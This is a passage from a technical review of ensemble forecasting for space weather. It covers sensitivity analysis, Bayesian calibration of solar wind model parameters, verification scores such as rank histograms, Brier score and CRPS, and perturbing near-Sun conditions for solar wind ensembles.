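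**Adaptive** schemes use the results so far to decide where to run the model next. Camporeale, Agnihotri and Rutjes (2016), in *Adaptive selection of sampling points for Uncertainty Quantification*, start with three runs, at the two ends and the middle of an input's range, and fit a smooth curve through the results. The candidates for the next run are the midpoints between neighboring runs. The scheme alternates between picking the candidate where the curve is steepest and the one where it is flattest, starting with the steepest, and refits the curve after each run.

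It alternates because both flat and steep regions of the curve shape the output distribution. Where the curve is flat, many inputs give nearly the same output, which makes that output likely. Where it is steep, a small range of inputs covers a wide range of outputs, so each of those outputs is unlikely.

Camporeale, Agnihotri and Rutjes tested the scheme on four problems: two formulas, a predator-prey model and an electrical oscillator. On one formula, a standard method with preset points would have needed at least twice as many runs to match the scheme's accuracy. The scheme also did much better than the standard method on the predator-prey model, but about the same on the other formula and the oscillator. These results are encouraging, but each test had only one uncertain input, with every value equally likely, and none used a space weather model. A CME ensemble has several inputs, so the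 tests don't show how much computing the scheme would save a forecaster.

**Polynomial chaos** takes a different approach to saving runs. It approximates the output as a weighted sum of polynomials in the inputs,

$$Y \approx \sum_k c_k \Psi_k(X)$$

and chooses the weights $c_k$ to match a modest number of real runs. Anyone can then evaluate the polynomial a million times at almost no cost, which makes it a kind of surrogate. The number of weights for $d$ inputs and polynomials up to degree $p$ is $(d+p)!/(d!\,p!)$. With six inputs that is 28 for degree two, 84 for degree three and 210 for degree four, so complicated responses soon require many runs again. The basic method isn't adaptive, but researchers can make it so by adding runs and terms where the fit is poor.

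### How many members are enough

If an event has probability $p$, the fraction of $N$ independent members in which it happens has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The table gives this error in percentage points.

| Members | 1% event | 10% event | 50% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

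Morley and colleagues ran 40 ensemble members. With that many, an event with a true probability of 10% could easily occur in two members or in six, which is enough to tell a 10% risk from a 50% risk but not from a 15% risk. Reducing the standard error for a 10% event to one percentage point takes 900 members.

Estimating the average and the spread takes fewer members than estimating a small probability. If the arrival times in a 40-member ensemble have a standard deviation of 10 hours, the average is uncertain by about 1.6 hours and the standard deviation by about 11%.

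The probabilities of rare events, including the storms that matter most, are the hardest to estimate. If none of 100 members produces an extreme storm, the estimated probability and its standard error are both zero. But if the true probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no hits in $N$ members is $(1-p)^N$, so 100 members will miss a 1% storm about 37% of the time and a 3% storm about 5% of the time. By a common rule of thumb, zero hits in $N$ members rules out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about $3/N$, which is 3% for 100 members and 7.5% for 40.

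A simple correction is to replace $k$ hits out of $N$ with $(k+1)/(N+2)$, which turns zero out of 100 into about 1%. It assumes that every probability was equally plausible beforehand, so the estimate will be too high for events that almost never happen. A forecaster with enough computing time for more runs can draw extra members from the extreme part of the input distribution and give each one less weight. If these members are drawn ten times as often as they would be from the original distribution, each gets a tenth of the usual weight. This is an example of importance sampling, which Camporeale used for a radiation belt ensemble of 225 runs in *A Bayesian Approach to Space Weather Prediction*.

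### Deciding which inputs to vary

Varying every input can take a lot of computing time, but leaving out an important one makes the ensemble spread too small. Variance-based sensitivity indices, also called Sobol' indices, help in choosing which inputs to vary by dividing the variance of the output among them.

Suppose errors in a CME's speed give its arrival time a standard deviation of 8 hours, and independent errors in the background wind give it a standard deviation of 6 hours. The variances add, 64 + 36 = 100, so the total standard deviation is 10 hours. Speed errors account for 64% of the variance, so knowing the wind perfectly would reduce the standard deviation only from 10 hours to 8.

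The first-order index of input $X_i$ measures the share that it explains alone:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

In words, hold $X_i$ at one value, average the output over all the other inputs, and see how much that average changes as $X_i$ changes. The total index also includes every effect that $X_i$ has in combination with other inputs:

$$T_i = \frac{E\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

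Here $X_{\sim i}$ means all the inputs except $X_i$. The total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other input were known exactly.

The difference between first-order and total indices matters when inputs interact. For example, suppose an output is the product of two inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Fixing either input leaves the average output at zero, so both first-order indices are zero, but both total indices are 1. A researcher who used the first-order indices to choose which inputs to fix would fix both, and the ensemble would have no spread. The safe rule is to fix an input only if its total index is close to zero.

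In *Bayesian Inference and Global Sensitivity Analysis for Ambient Solar Wind Prediction* (2023), Issan, Riley and colleagues applied these indices to a fast chain of models for the ambient wind. A magnetic field model provides the input to the WSA speed formula, and HUX, a simpler relative of HUXt, carries the wind out to Earth. They varied 11 parameters (one in the field model, eight in WSA and two in HUX) and gave each a uniform distribution over a range from earlier studies.

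To estimate the indices, they drew two Latin hypercube samples of $N = 10{,}000$ points each, then made $d = 11$ more by swapping one parameter at a time between them. This took $N(d+2) = 130{,}000$ runs for each of three solar rotations in 2006 and 2007. The output was the root-mean-square error in hourly wind speed compared with measurements from the ACE spacecraft.

The five most influential parameters were the same, in the same order, for all three rotations, and all five belong to WSA. The first is the 1 inside the large brackets of the WSA formula given earlier, which Issan and colleagues call $\beta$. The other four are, in order, the 0.8, which sets how much the wind slows toward the edge of a coronal hole; the exponent 2/9, which sets how strongly the spreading of the field slows the wind; the maximum speed (910 km/s in that version, the sum of 285 and 625); and the 2 that divides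 $\theta_b$, which sets how quickly the wind speeds up away from the edge. The remaining six parameters each had a total index below 0.05. The first-order indices for the wind speed itself were much smaller than the total ones, so interactions between the parameters matter a lot.

This ranking depends on the ranges the researchers chose. They varied $\beta$ from 1 to 1.75, and because the formula cubes the bracket, that change multiplies the second term by more than five deep inside a coronal hole. So it is not surprising that $\beta$ ranked first, or that the ensemble's 95% range for one rotation included speeds of 1,800 km/s, far above anything the ambient wind reaches. With a narrower range, $\beta$ would probably have ranked lower.

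One AWSoM run takes about 7,000 core hours, and Issan's design with six inputs would have required 80,000 runs per rotation. Jivani and colleagues instead made 200 runs for each of two rotations, one near the maximum of the solar cycle and one near the minimum, and discarded those that failed or gave impossible winds. They fitted polynomial chaos expansions of degree two to the remaining 174 and 199 runs, and calculated the indices directly from the expansions' weights.

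Three of the six numerical inputs dominated at solar maximum: the factor that scales the magnetogram, the wave energy per unit of field strength, and a length that controls how turbulence heats the plasma. Only the first two dominated at solar minimum. The researchers repeated the calculation with smaller random subsets of their runs. With 20 or 40 runs they could not reliably tell which inputs mattered, but with 120 or more the ranking was fairly stable.

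A ranking from one model may not apply to another. Multiplying the magnetogram by a constant has a large effect in AWSoM, where the field strength determines how much energy heats the wind. It would have no effect on the WSA speeds in Issan's chain, because the expansion factor is a ratio of field strengths and the constant cancels. Errors that change the pattern of the magnetogram would still affect those speeds, but Issan and colleagues did not vary the magnetogram, so their study doesn't show by how much.

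The ranking of inputs can also change with conditions. According to *Quantifying uncertainties in the quiet-time ionosphere-thermosphere*, the largest contributor to uncertainty in the ionosphere's electron density is the north-south component of the solar wind's magnetic field when that component is zero or southward, and the solar wind's speed when it is northward.

Screening methods take less computation but give less information. *Forecasting the Ambient Solar Wind with Numerical Models. II* (2020) ranks the WSA coefficients by measuring the local slope of the output at many points. This identifies the coefficients that hardly matter but doesn't give each coefficient's share of the output variance.

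### Getting the distributions right

The figures for ensemble size cover only sampling error, and a wrong input distribution can cause a much larger error. In the earlier example, a CME travels to Earth at a constant speed of 500 ± 50 km/s. It must exceed 595 km/s to arrive within 70 hours, which has a probability of 2.8%. If the real uncertainty is ±100 km/s, the probability is 17%. An ensemble of a million members drawn from the narrower distribution would then give 2.8%, about a sixth of the correct probability, with a sampling error of less than 0.02 percentage points.

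Forecasters often start with a range based on expert judgment, as Jivani and colleagues did. A better source, when it exists, is a record of past errors in the same input. But nobody can measure a quantity like $\beta$ directly, so its distribution has to come from comparing model output with observations. Bayes' rule provides a way to do this:

$$\pi(x \mid z) = \frac{\pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(x)}{\pi(z)}$$

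The prior $\pi(x)$ is the distribution assumed for the inputs before looking at the observations $z$. The likelihood $\pi(z \mid x)$ is how probable those observations would be if the inputs were $x$. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled so that the total probability is one, and it becomes the new input distribution.

Suppose the prior for a CME's speed is 500 ± 50 km/s and an independent measurement gives 440 ± 50 km/s. If both follow normal distributions, the posterior is 470 ± 35 km/s. Its mean lies halfway between the two values because they are equally precise, and its uncertainty is smaller than either of theirs.

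The posterior for a chain of solar wind models has no simple formula, so Issan and colleagues sampled it using Markov chain Monte Carlo. In its basic form, this method starts from one set of parameter values, proposes another, and runs the model to check how well the new set fits the observations. It always moves to a set with a higher posterior probability and sometimes to one with a lower probability. After many steps, the sets it has visited form a sample from the posterior. They estimated the five influential parameters separately for ten solar rotations, which took about 65 million runs of the model chain.

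For two consecutive rotations, the standard parameter values gave typical speed errors of 116 and 98 km/s, while the averages of the new ensembles gave errors of 45 and 56 km/s. However, the researchers had fitted the parameters to the same measurements they used to calculate these errors, so the comparison does not test how well the ensembles forecast.

The posteriors also changed unpredictably from one rotation to the next. Those for $\beta$ and the exponent hardly overlapped between the two rotations, so a forecaster using last month's posterior would often exclude the values that fit this month. Issan and colleagues recommend the method for reconstructing past conditions but question whether the model chain suits real-time forecasting. They suspect that the parameters compensate for physics that the models leave out.

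Their calculation may also have made the posteriors too narrow. It treats the errors in the hourly speeds as independent, each with a standard deviation of 80 km/s. But if a fast stream arrives a day late, the model will be wrong in the same direction for many hours in a row. Counting each of those hours as new evidence makes the parameters look more certain than they are. Two possible remedies are to allow for persistent errors and to pool the posteriors from many past rotations. The pooled distribution would be wider and would fit any one rotation less well, but it would include the month-to-month changes that a forecast has to account for.

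## Reading the spread as a probability and testing it

Suppose five ensemble members predict solar wind speeds of 420, 450, 480, 520 and 580 km/s for noon tomorrow. The simplest way to turn them into a probability is to count the members above a chosen speed. Two of the five are above 500 km/s, so the ensemble gives a 40% chance of exceeding that speed.

The members, sorted from lowest to highest, can be read as percentiles. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) puts the $k$-th lowest of $K$ members at level $(k-0.5)/K$, so these five are the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles. The forecast is then a median of 480 km/s, with an 80% chance of a speed between 420 and 580 km/s.

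Counting gives a probability of zero for any speed above the highest member. A smoothed density avoids this by replacing each member with a small bell curve and averaging the curves. The chance of exceeding 600 km/s becomes 5% if each curve has a standard deviation of 30 km/s, and 10% if it has one of 60 km/s. The chance of exceeding 500 km/s changes much less, to 41% and 44%. With so few members, the probability of an extreme speed depends largely on how much smoothing the forecaster chooses.

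### Why 60% of members need not mean a 60% chance

Edward-Inatimi, Owens and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Probabilistic Solar-Wind Forecasts Driven by the Wang-Sheeley-Arge Model*, warn that if 60% of the members predict an event, its probability isn't necessarily 60%. One reason is that all the members may share an error. If the model runs 40 km/s too fast, the five speeds above should be 380, 410, 440, 480 and 540 km/s. Only one of those exceeds 500 km/s, so the estimated chance falls from 40% to 20%.

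Small ensembles can also give misleading probabilities by chance, even when the model and the input distribution are perfect. Suppose the true chance of a storm is 10% on half of all days and 30% on the other half, and five members sample it correctly. When three of the five predict a storm, the forecast probability is 60%, but a storm follows on only 29% of those days because the true chance is never above 30%.

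To check a forecast of 60%, forecasters have to collect many such forecasts and count how often the event followed, because after any one forecast the event either happens or it doesn't. In an example from Camporeale and colleagues, a rain model is reliable if it rains after about 70% of its forecasts of a 70% chance, and if the same holds for every other probability it gives.

### What the spread should match

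The spread of a calibrated ensemble should match the typical error of the ensemble mean. If $\bar{x}$ is the mean of $N$ members, $y$ the observation and $s^2$ the variance of the members (calculated with $N-1$ in the denominator), then on average over many forecasts

$$E\left[(\bar{x}-y)^2\right] = \frac{N+1}{N}\,E\left[s^2\right]$$

The factor comes from treating the observation as one more draw from the same distribution as the members. If that distribution has variance $\sigma^2$, the squared distance from its center averages $\sigma^2$ for the observation and $\sigma^2/N$ for the mean of $N$ independent members. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is the sum of the two. The five members above have a standard deviation of 62 km/s, so if that is typical of the ensemble, its mean should have a root-mean-square error of about 68 km/s. With 50 members and the same spread, the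 error would be 63 km/s.

A constant bias distorts this comparison. If every run is 40 km/s too fast, the squared error rises by 1,600 but the spread doesn't change, so the ensemble looks too narrow. The right correction is to subtract 40 km/s from each run without widening the spread. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) note in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that people often overlook this. Errors in the observations also add to the apparent error, so forecasters should subtract their variance before making the comparison.

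The relation between spread and error holds only on average, so a small error after a wide spread is not a failure, and a narrow spread doesn't prove that a forecast is accurate. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 km/s, about half will be smaller than 40 km/s and one in twenty larger than 118 km/s. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Spread skill correlation* entry likewise describes the spread as an estimate of the expected error, not of the error in an individual case.

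For this reason, a low correlation between spread and error is weak evidence against an ensemble. Suppose the true uncertainty is 30 km/s on half of all days and 60 km/s on the rest, and a perfect ensemble always gives the right figure. The correlation between its spread and the size of its error is still only 0.39. If the uncertainty were the same every day, the correlation would be zero. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, conclude that the spread is probably most useful for predicting the error when it is unusually large or small. A better test is to group forecasts by spread and compare each group's root-mean-square error with its spread.

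### The rank histogram

A rank histogram tests more than the width of the ensemble. Building one takes four steps:

1. Sort the members of one forecast from lowest to highest. $N$ members divide the range of possible values into $N+1$ slots, including one below the lowest member and one above the highest.
2. Find the slot that contains the observation.
3. Do the same for many forecasts.
4. Plot how many observations fell into each slot.

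The five members above divide the possible speeds into six slots. An observed speed of 560 km/s lies between 520 and 580, so it falls in the fifth. If the observation behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to fall in any of the six, and over many forecasts the histogram will be flat.

| Shape | Where the observations fall | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Equally often in every slot | Consistent with a calibrated ensemble |
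| U | Too often near or beyond the ends | Members too close together |
| Dome | Too often in the middle | Members too far apart |
| Slope up to the right | Too often in the high slots | Members too low |
| Slope down to the right | Too often in the low slots | Members too high |

Edward-Inatimi and colleagues count the members above the observation instead of those below it, which reverses the two slopes.

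A flat histogram also implies how often the observation should fall between the lowest and highest members. Two of the $N+1$ slots lie outside that range, so *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) gives the expected share inside as $(N-1)/(N+1)$. For five members that is 67%, compared with the 80% that the percentile formula gave. For 100 members the figures are 98% and 99%, so the choice of formula matters mainly for small ensembles.

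Random variation makes every histogram uneven. With 600 independent forecasts and six slots, each slot should contain about 100 observations, give or take 9. The usual tests for flatness assume this independence, but Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, points out that successive ranks generally aren't independent. One late solar wind stream affects many hourly ranks in a row, so a few such streams can make a year's histogram look clearly uneven.

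Some irregularities come from the model's settings. Edward-Inatimi and colleagues found that spikes at both ends of their histograms usually persisted even with more data, because the model has minimum and maximum wind speeds. An observation outside those limits is higher or lower than every ensemble member's prediction, however much the inputs vary.

### What a flat histogram can hide

An ensemble can have a flat rank histogram and still be useless. Suppose a forecaster draws each day's members at random from a long record of past wind speeds. The observation is then another draw from the same record, so the histogram is flat and the average spread matches the error. But the forecast is the same every day apart from sampling noise, so it can't warn of any particular event.

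Opposite faults can also cancel. If an ensemble is too high in some conditions and too low in others, the two sloped histograms add up to a U. A third set of forecasts with too wide a spread produces a dome, and adding it can make the total flat even though none of the three sets is reliable. The U comes from the opposing biases rather than a narrow spread, so widening the ensemble would be the wrong response.

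Dirkson and Buehner constructed a less obvious case. They simulated 100,000 unbiased forecasts with 50 members each. Over the whole set, each member had four times the variance of the truth, but the histogram was flat and the spread matched the error.

The problem appeared only when the forecast was far from average. With the covariances Dirkson and Buehner chose, when the ensemble mean was two standard deviations above average, the truth averaged only about 1.1 above. The ensemble therefore predicted extreme values much too often. They also show that this combination of errors is plausible in operational weather ensembles.

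One recommendation is to check separately whether the members and the truth have the same long-run mean, whether they have the same long-run variance, and whether the members correlate with each other as strongly as with the truth. Another option is to group the forecasts, for example into slow and fast predicted wind, and draw a histogram for each group.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram tests the probabilities directly. It groups forecasts by the probability they gave for an event and plots how often the event occurred in each group against that probability. For a calibrated forecast, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than forecast.

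Solar flare forecasts provide a long record for this test, although they come mostly from historical flare rates and human judgment, not ensembles. Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, examined NOAA's probabilities for flares of class M and class X, the strongest class. The day-ahead M-class probabilities were generally well calibrated. When NOAA gave an 80% chance three days ahead, M-class flares occurred only about 60% of the time. X-class probabilities above 20% were mostly too high, but this result is noisy because NOAA rarely issued them.

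Met Office forecasts above about 30% were generally too high, and more so for later days of the forecast, according to *Flare forecasting at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre* (2017). The line of points was also flatter by the fourth day, so the frequency of flares differed less between low and high forecasts. A completely flat line would mean the forecasts could not distinguish one day from another.

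Small ensembles produce a line that is too flat even when their members are perfect. In the earlier example with true storm chances of 10% and 30%, a storm follows on 14% of the days when none of the five members predicts one, and on 29% of the days when three do. The ensemble looks overconfident only because it is small. Dirkson and Buehner note that the effect is strongest when the event is hard to predict.

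### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score reduces the accuracy of a set of probability forecasts to one number:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The ensemble at the start of this section gave a 40% chance of exceeding 500 km/s. That forecast contributes $(0.4-1)^2 = 0.36$ if the observed speed is 560 km/s, and $(0.4-0)^2 = 0.16$ if the wind stays below 500 km/s.

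Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected contribution is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $q = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

The score splits into three parts. Put the forecasts into $K$ groups, where group $k$ contains $n_k$ forecasts of probability $p_k$ and the event followed with frequency $\bar{o}_k$. With $\bar{o}$ as the overall frequency,

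$$BS = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The reliability term measures how far the points in the reliability diagram lie from the diagonal, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the observed frequency differs between groups, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. The split is exact when all forecasts in a group have the same probability.

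As an example, take 100 days on which a forecaster gives either a 60% or a 10% chance of wind above 500 km/s:

| Forecast | Days | Days above 500 km/s | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |

The event happened on 20 of the 100 days, so the uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The reliability term is only 0.0025, because both probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. The resolution is 0.0225, so the Brier score is 0.0025 − 0.0225 + 0.16 = 0.14. Climatology, a forecast of 20% every day, is perfectly reliable but has no resolution, so it scores 0.16.

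Reliability and resolution can conflict when forecasters tune an ensemble. Making the members more varied may bring the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies, but it can also make the forecasts much the same from day to day.

Comparing Brier scores for different events is misleading because the uncertainty term varies between events. Edward-Inatimi and colleagues give an uncertainty of about 0.25 for solar wind above its median speed, roughly 400 km/s, and about 0.05 for wind above 600 km/s. A Brier score of 0.05 would be excellent for the first event but no better than climatology for the second.

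### The CRPS

The Brier score depends on a single threshold. In the five-member example, observed speeds of 510 and 560 km/s both give 0.36, because both are above 500. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this by adding up the Brier score over every possible threshold:

$$CRPS = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[F(x) - H(x-y)\right]^2 dx$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $x$, which for an ensemble is the fraction of members at or below $x$. $H$ is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observation $y$. For the five members and an observed speed of 560 km/s, the calculation is:

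| Range (km/s) | Width | $F$ | $H$ | Width × $(F-H)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420–450 | 30 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 450–480 | 30 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 480–520 | 40 | 0.6 | 0 | 14.4 |
| 520–560 | 40 | 0.8 | 0 | 25.6 |
| 560–580 | 20 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The total is 46.8 km/s. An equivalent formula uses the members directly:

$$CRPS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|x_i-x_j|$$

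The first term, the average distance from the members to the observation, is 78 km/s. The second, half the average distance between members (including each member's zero distance from itself), is 31.2 km/s. The difference is again 46.8 km/s.

The CRPS has the same units as the forecast quantity. For a forecast of a single value, the second term vanishes and the CRPS is simply the absolute error, so forecasters can compare an ensemble directly with a deterministic run. The mean of the five members is 490 km/s, which gives:

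| Observed speed | Brier contribution | CRPS | Error of the ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 km/s | 0.36 | 46.8 km/s | 70 km/s |
| 510 km/s | 0.36 | 20.8 km/s | 20 km/s |

At 560 km/s the ensemble scores much better than its mean, because some members were close to the high speed that occurred. At 510 km/s it scores slightly worse. If the wind had been exactly 490 km/s, the mean would have had no error and the ensemble would still have scored 16.8 km/s. A single-value forecast that happens to be exactly right will always score better than an ensemble with any spread, so one case can't show which method is better. Averaged over the two cases in the table, the ensemble scores 33.8 km/s and its mean 45 km/s, but a reliable comparison needs many more cases.

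The formula for a finite ensemble also penalizes small ensembles. If the members are independent draws from the correct distribution, the expected CRPS is $1 + 1/N$ times its value for an unlimited number of members. The penalty is 20% for five members and 2% for 50. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, adds that the formula rewards overconfident ensembles. A "fair" version replaces $2N^2$ with $2N(N-1)$, which lowers the two scores in the example to 39 and 13 km/s. This version removes the penalty only if the members are independent.

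A poor CRPS doesn't show whether the spread was too wide or too narrow, or whether all the members were biased. Because it is calculated separately for each time, it can also miss how the forecast develops from one time to the next. ECMWF's *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025) illustrates this with an 11-member forecast of river flow over ten days. The members agreed on roughly how much water would come but put the peak on different days. The researchers made a second set of forecasts by joining up each day's percentiles, which wrongly suggested that the members agreed on the day of the peak but not on the amount of water.

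Both sets had the same CRPS on every day because they contained the same daily values. But for the total flow over ten days, the CRPS was 127 for the real members and 438 for the joined percentiles. The same problem would arise with a fast solar wind stream whose arrival time is uncertain. To forecast how long the wind will stay above 600 km/s, a forecaster should calculate the duration in each member and then look at the distribution of durations.

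### Skill scores

A CRPS of 40 km/s means little without knowing how hard the wind was to predict. A skill score compares the forecast with a reference, usually climatology:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{score of the forecast}}{\text{score of the reference}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast as good as the reference has a score of 0, and a worse forecast has a negative score. In the 100-day example, the Brier skill score is 1 − 0.14/0.16 = 0.125.

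The result depends heavily on the choice of reference. Edward-Inatimi and colleagues used a single value, the mean wind speed over each test period. A forecast giving the full distribution of past speeds would be harder to beat. If the speeds followed a bell curve, that forecast would have a skill of about 0.29 against the mean without using any information about the current state of the Sun, so positive skill against the mean is weaker evidence than it may seem.

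Changes over the solar cycle can inflate skill in a similar way. Suppose storms occur on 2% of days in quiet years and 18% in active years. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance every day in quiet years and 18% every day in active years has a skill of about 7% against a constant forecast of 10%. A reference that follows the solar cycle would reduce that skill to zero. Another useful reference is persistence, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today.

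### Scoring rare storms

Forecasts of severe storms and X-class flares are hard to score because both events are rare. X-class flares occurred on 254 of the 9,828 days that Camporeale and Berger examined, or 2.6%. A forecast of no flare every day would have been right 97.4% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.026. A constant forecast of 2.6% would have scored 0.025. NOAA's day-ahead forecasts scored 0.02, but because that score is rounded to two decimal places, their skill relative to the constant 2.6% forecast could be anywhere from about 1% to 40%.

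Camporeale and Berger therefore put more weight on yes-or-no measures. At a 50% cutoff, NOAA's day-ahead forecasts detected only 8% of the X-class days, compared with 21% for persistence. That matters to a user who acts only when the forecast probability is above 50%. But even a well-calibrated forecast will seldom give such a rare event a 50% chance, so a low detection rate at that cutoff doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong.

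They also looked for the cutoff that gave the largest difference between the share of flare days with a warning and the share of quiet days with one. For NOAA's X-class forecasts, the best cutoff was 5%, and they took this as a sign that the probabilities were too low. That seems mistaken. Warning on any day with an above-average risk increases the difference, so the best cutoff for a calibrated forecast is the event's long-run frequency. X-class flares occurred on 2.6% of days, and the next value that NOAA issues above that is 5%. Similarly, M-class flares occurred on 20.6% of days, and the best day-ahead cutoff for them was 20%.

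Estimates based on few events are also uncertain. If a storm follows five out of ten independent forecasts of 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from 19% to 81%. With 50 out of 100, it runs from 40% to 60%. *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (Kubo, Den and Ishii, 2017) reports a similarly wider interval for the rarer flares in Japan's forecasts. No flare followed 43% of the warnings for class M and above, with an interval of 40% to 46%. For class X, no flare followed 66% of the warnings, with an interval of 55% to 76%.

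Testing forecasts only on storms favors forecasters who exaggerate. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated observations, in which one third of the variance was predictable and the rest was random. It compared a perfect forecast, which used the predictable part, with climatology and with an "extremist" forecast that always added 2.5 standard deviations to the perfect one.

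| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of observations only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Climatology | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecast was by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. Extreme observations usually happen when the random part is also large, which no forecaster can predict. In this simulation, the perfect forecast was on average only about a third as far above normal as the extreme observation. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) therefore warns that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a disaster have a reason to keep predicting disasters.

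Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this distortion. For example, a forecaster can check every occasion when the ensemble gave at least a 30% chance of a severe storm, whether or not one occurred. If researchers report results for observed extremes, they should label them separately from the scores for all dates, as *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) does.

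Another option is to score every case but give more weight to high thresholds:

$$twCRPS = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\left[F(x)-H(x-y)\right]^2dx$$

With $w(x)$ set to 1 above a storm threshold and 0 below it, the score still penalizes false alarms, because a forecast that gave a high chance of a storm scores worse when the day is quiet. With this weighting, Lerch and colleagues' extremist forecast scored 0.575, compared with 0.018 for the perfect forecast and 0.019 for climatology. The last two are so close because most cases contribute almost nothing to either score. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues tested how reliably they could identify the better of two forecasts from a limited record using each score. The weighted scores generally did no better than the ordinary ones.

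## Solar wind ensembles: varying conditions near the Sun

Enlil and HUXt normally start at 21.5 solar radii, and some other models at 30. No spacecraft routinely measures the wind at either distance, so forecasters have to infer it from magnetograms. Owens (2020), in *Quantifying CME arrival time uncertainty with mega ensembles*, attributes most of the error in near-Earth forecasts to conditions at this inner boundary rather than to the physics or numerics of the models that simulate the wind beyond it.

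Errors enter at several points between the telescope and the boundary. A full map leaves out any active region that has recently emerged on the far side of the Sun. Telescopes near Earth also measure the poles poorly, and when the Sun is quiet, the polar fields strongly affect the position and width of the band of slow wind around the equator. Maps also differ depending on the observatory and how the data are processed. WSA adds further errors because its two models of the coronal field don't match perfectly where they meet and its speed formula is empirical.

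Many of these errors move the boundary between slow and fast wind, and Earth is often close to that boundary. *Quantifying Uncertainties in Solar Wind Forecasting* (Heinemann, Pomoell and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which moving 4 degrees north or south of Earth's position changed the wind speed by up to 125 km/s, and moving 12 degrees changed it by up to 283 km/s. A map that shows the right streams on the Sun can therefore still produce the wrong wind speed at Earth if the boundary between them is slightly misplaced.

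### Sampling the wind around Earth's path

Owens and Riley (2017), in *Probabilistic Solar Wind Forecasting Using Large Ensembles of Near‐Sun Conditions*, built an ensemble on the assumption that the map of solar wind speeds near the Sun has the right general pattern in slightly the wrong place. As the Sun rotates, the sub-Earth point (the point on the map directly below Earth) traces a path through all longitudes in about 27 days. The speeds along this path are the input for a forecast at Earth. Owens and Riley moved the path, which has the same effect as distorting the map but takes much less computation.

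They couldn't simply choose a random latitude at each longitude, because a map that is wrong at one longitude is probably wrong in a similar way at the next. They used a smooth wave instead:

$$\theta(\phi) = \theta_E + \theta_{\max}\sin(n\phi + \phi_0)$$

Here $\theta_E$ is Earth's latitude, $\phi$ is longitude on the Sun, $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest displacement, $n$ is the number of waves around the Sun, and $\phi_0$ sets where the wave starts. With $n = 0$ the whole path moves north or south by a constant amount, and with $n = 1$ it tilts.

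This first version used a regular grid of values rather than random draws. It combined 16 values of $\theta_{\max}$ from 0 to 15 degrees, three values of $n$ (0, 0.5 and 1) and 12 starting points, for a total of 576 paths. In 66 of them the sine term is zero at every longitude, so they repeat the unperturbed path.

The limit on $\theta_{\max}$ matters most. If it is too small, all the members follow nearly the same path. If it is too large, the members span the full range of speeds at almost every longitude, and the ensemble exaggerates the uncertainty. Limits of 10, 15 and 20 degrees, which are comparable to the width of the slow wind band, gave similar results.

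### Carrying each version to Earth

A full three-dimensional simulation took several processor hours per solar rotation, too long for 576 members. Owens and Riley used a one-dimensional "upwind" scheme, which ignores the magnetic field, gravity and pressure, and assumes that the pattern of wind rotates with the Sun without changing. It steps outward one solar radius at a time:

$$v_{r+1,\phi} = v_{r,\phi} + \frac{\Delta r\,\Omega}{v_{r,\phi}}\left(\frac{v_{r,\phi+1}-v_{r,\phi}}{\Delta\phi}\right)$$

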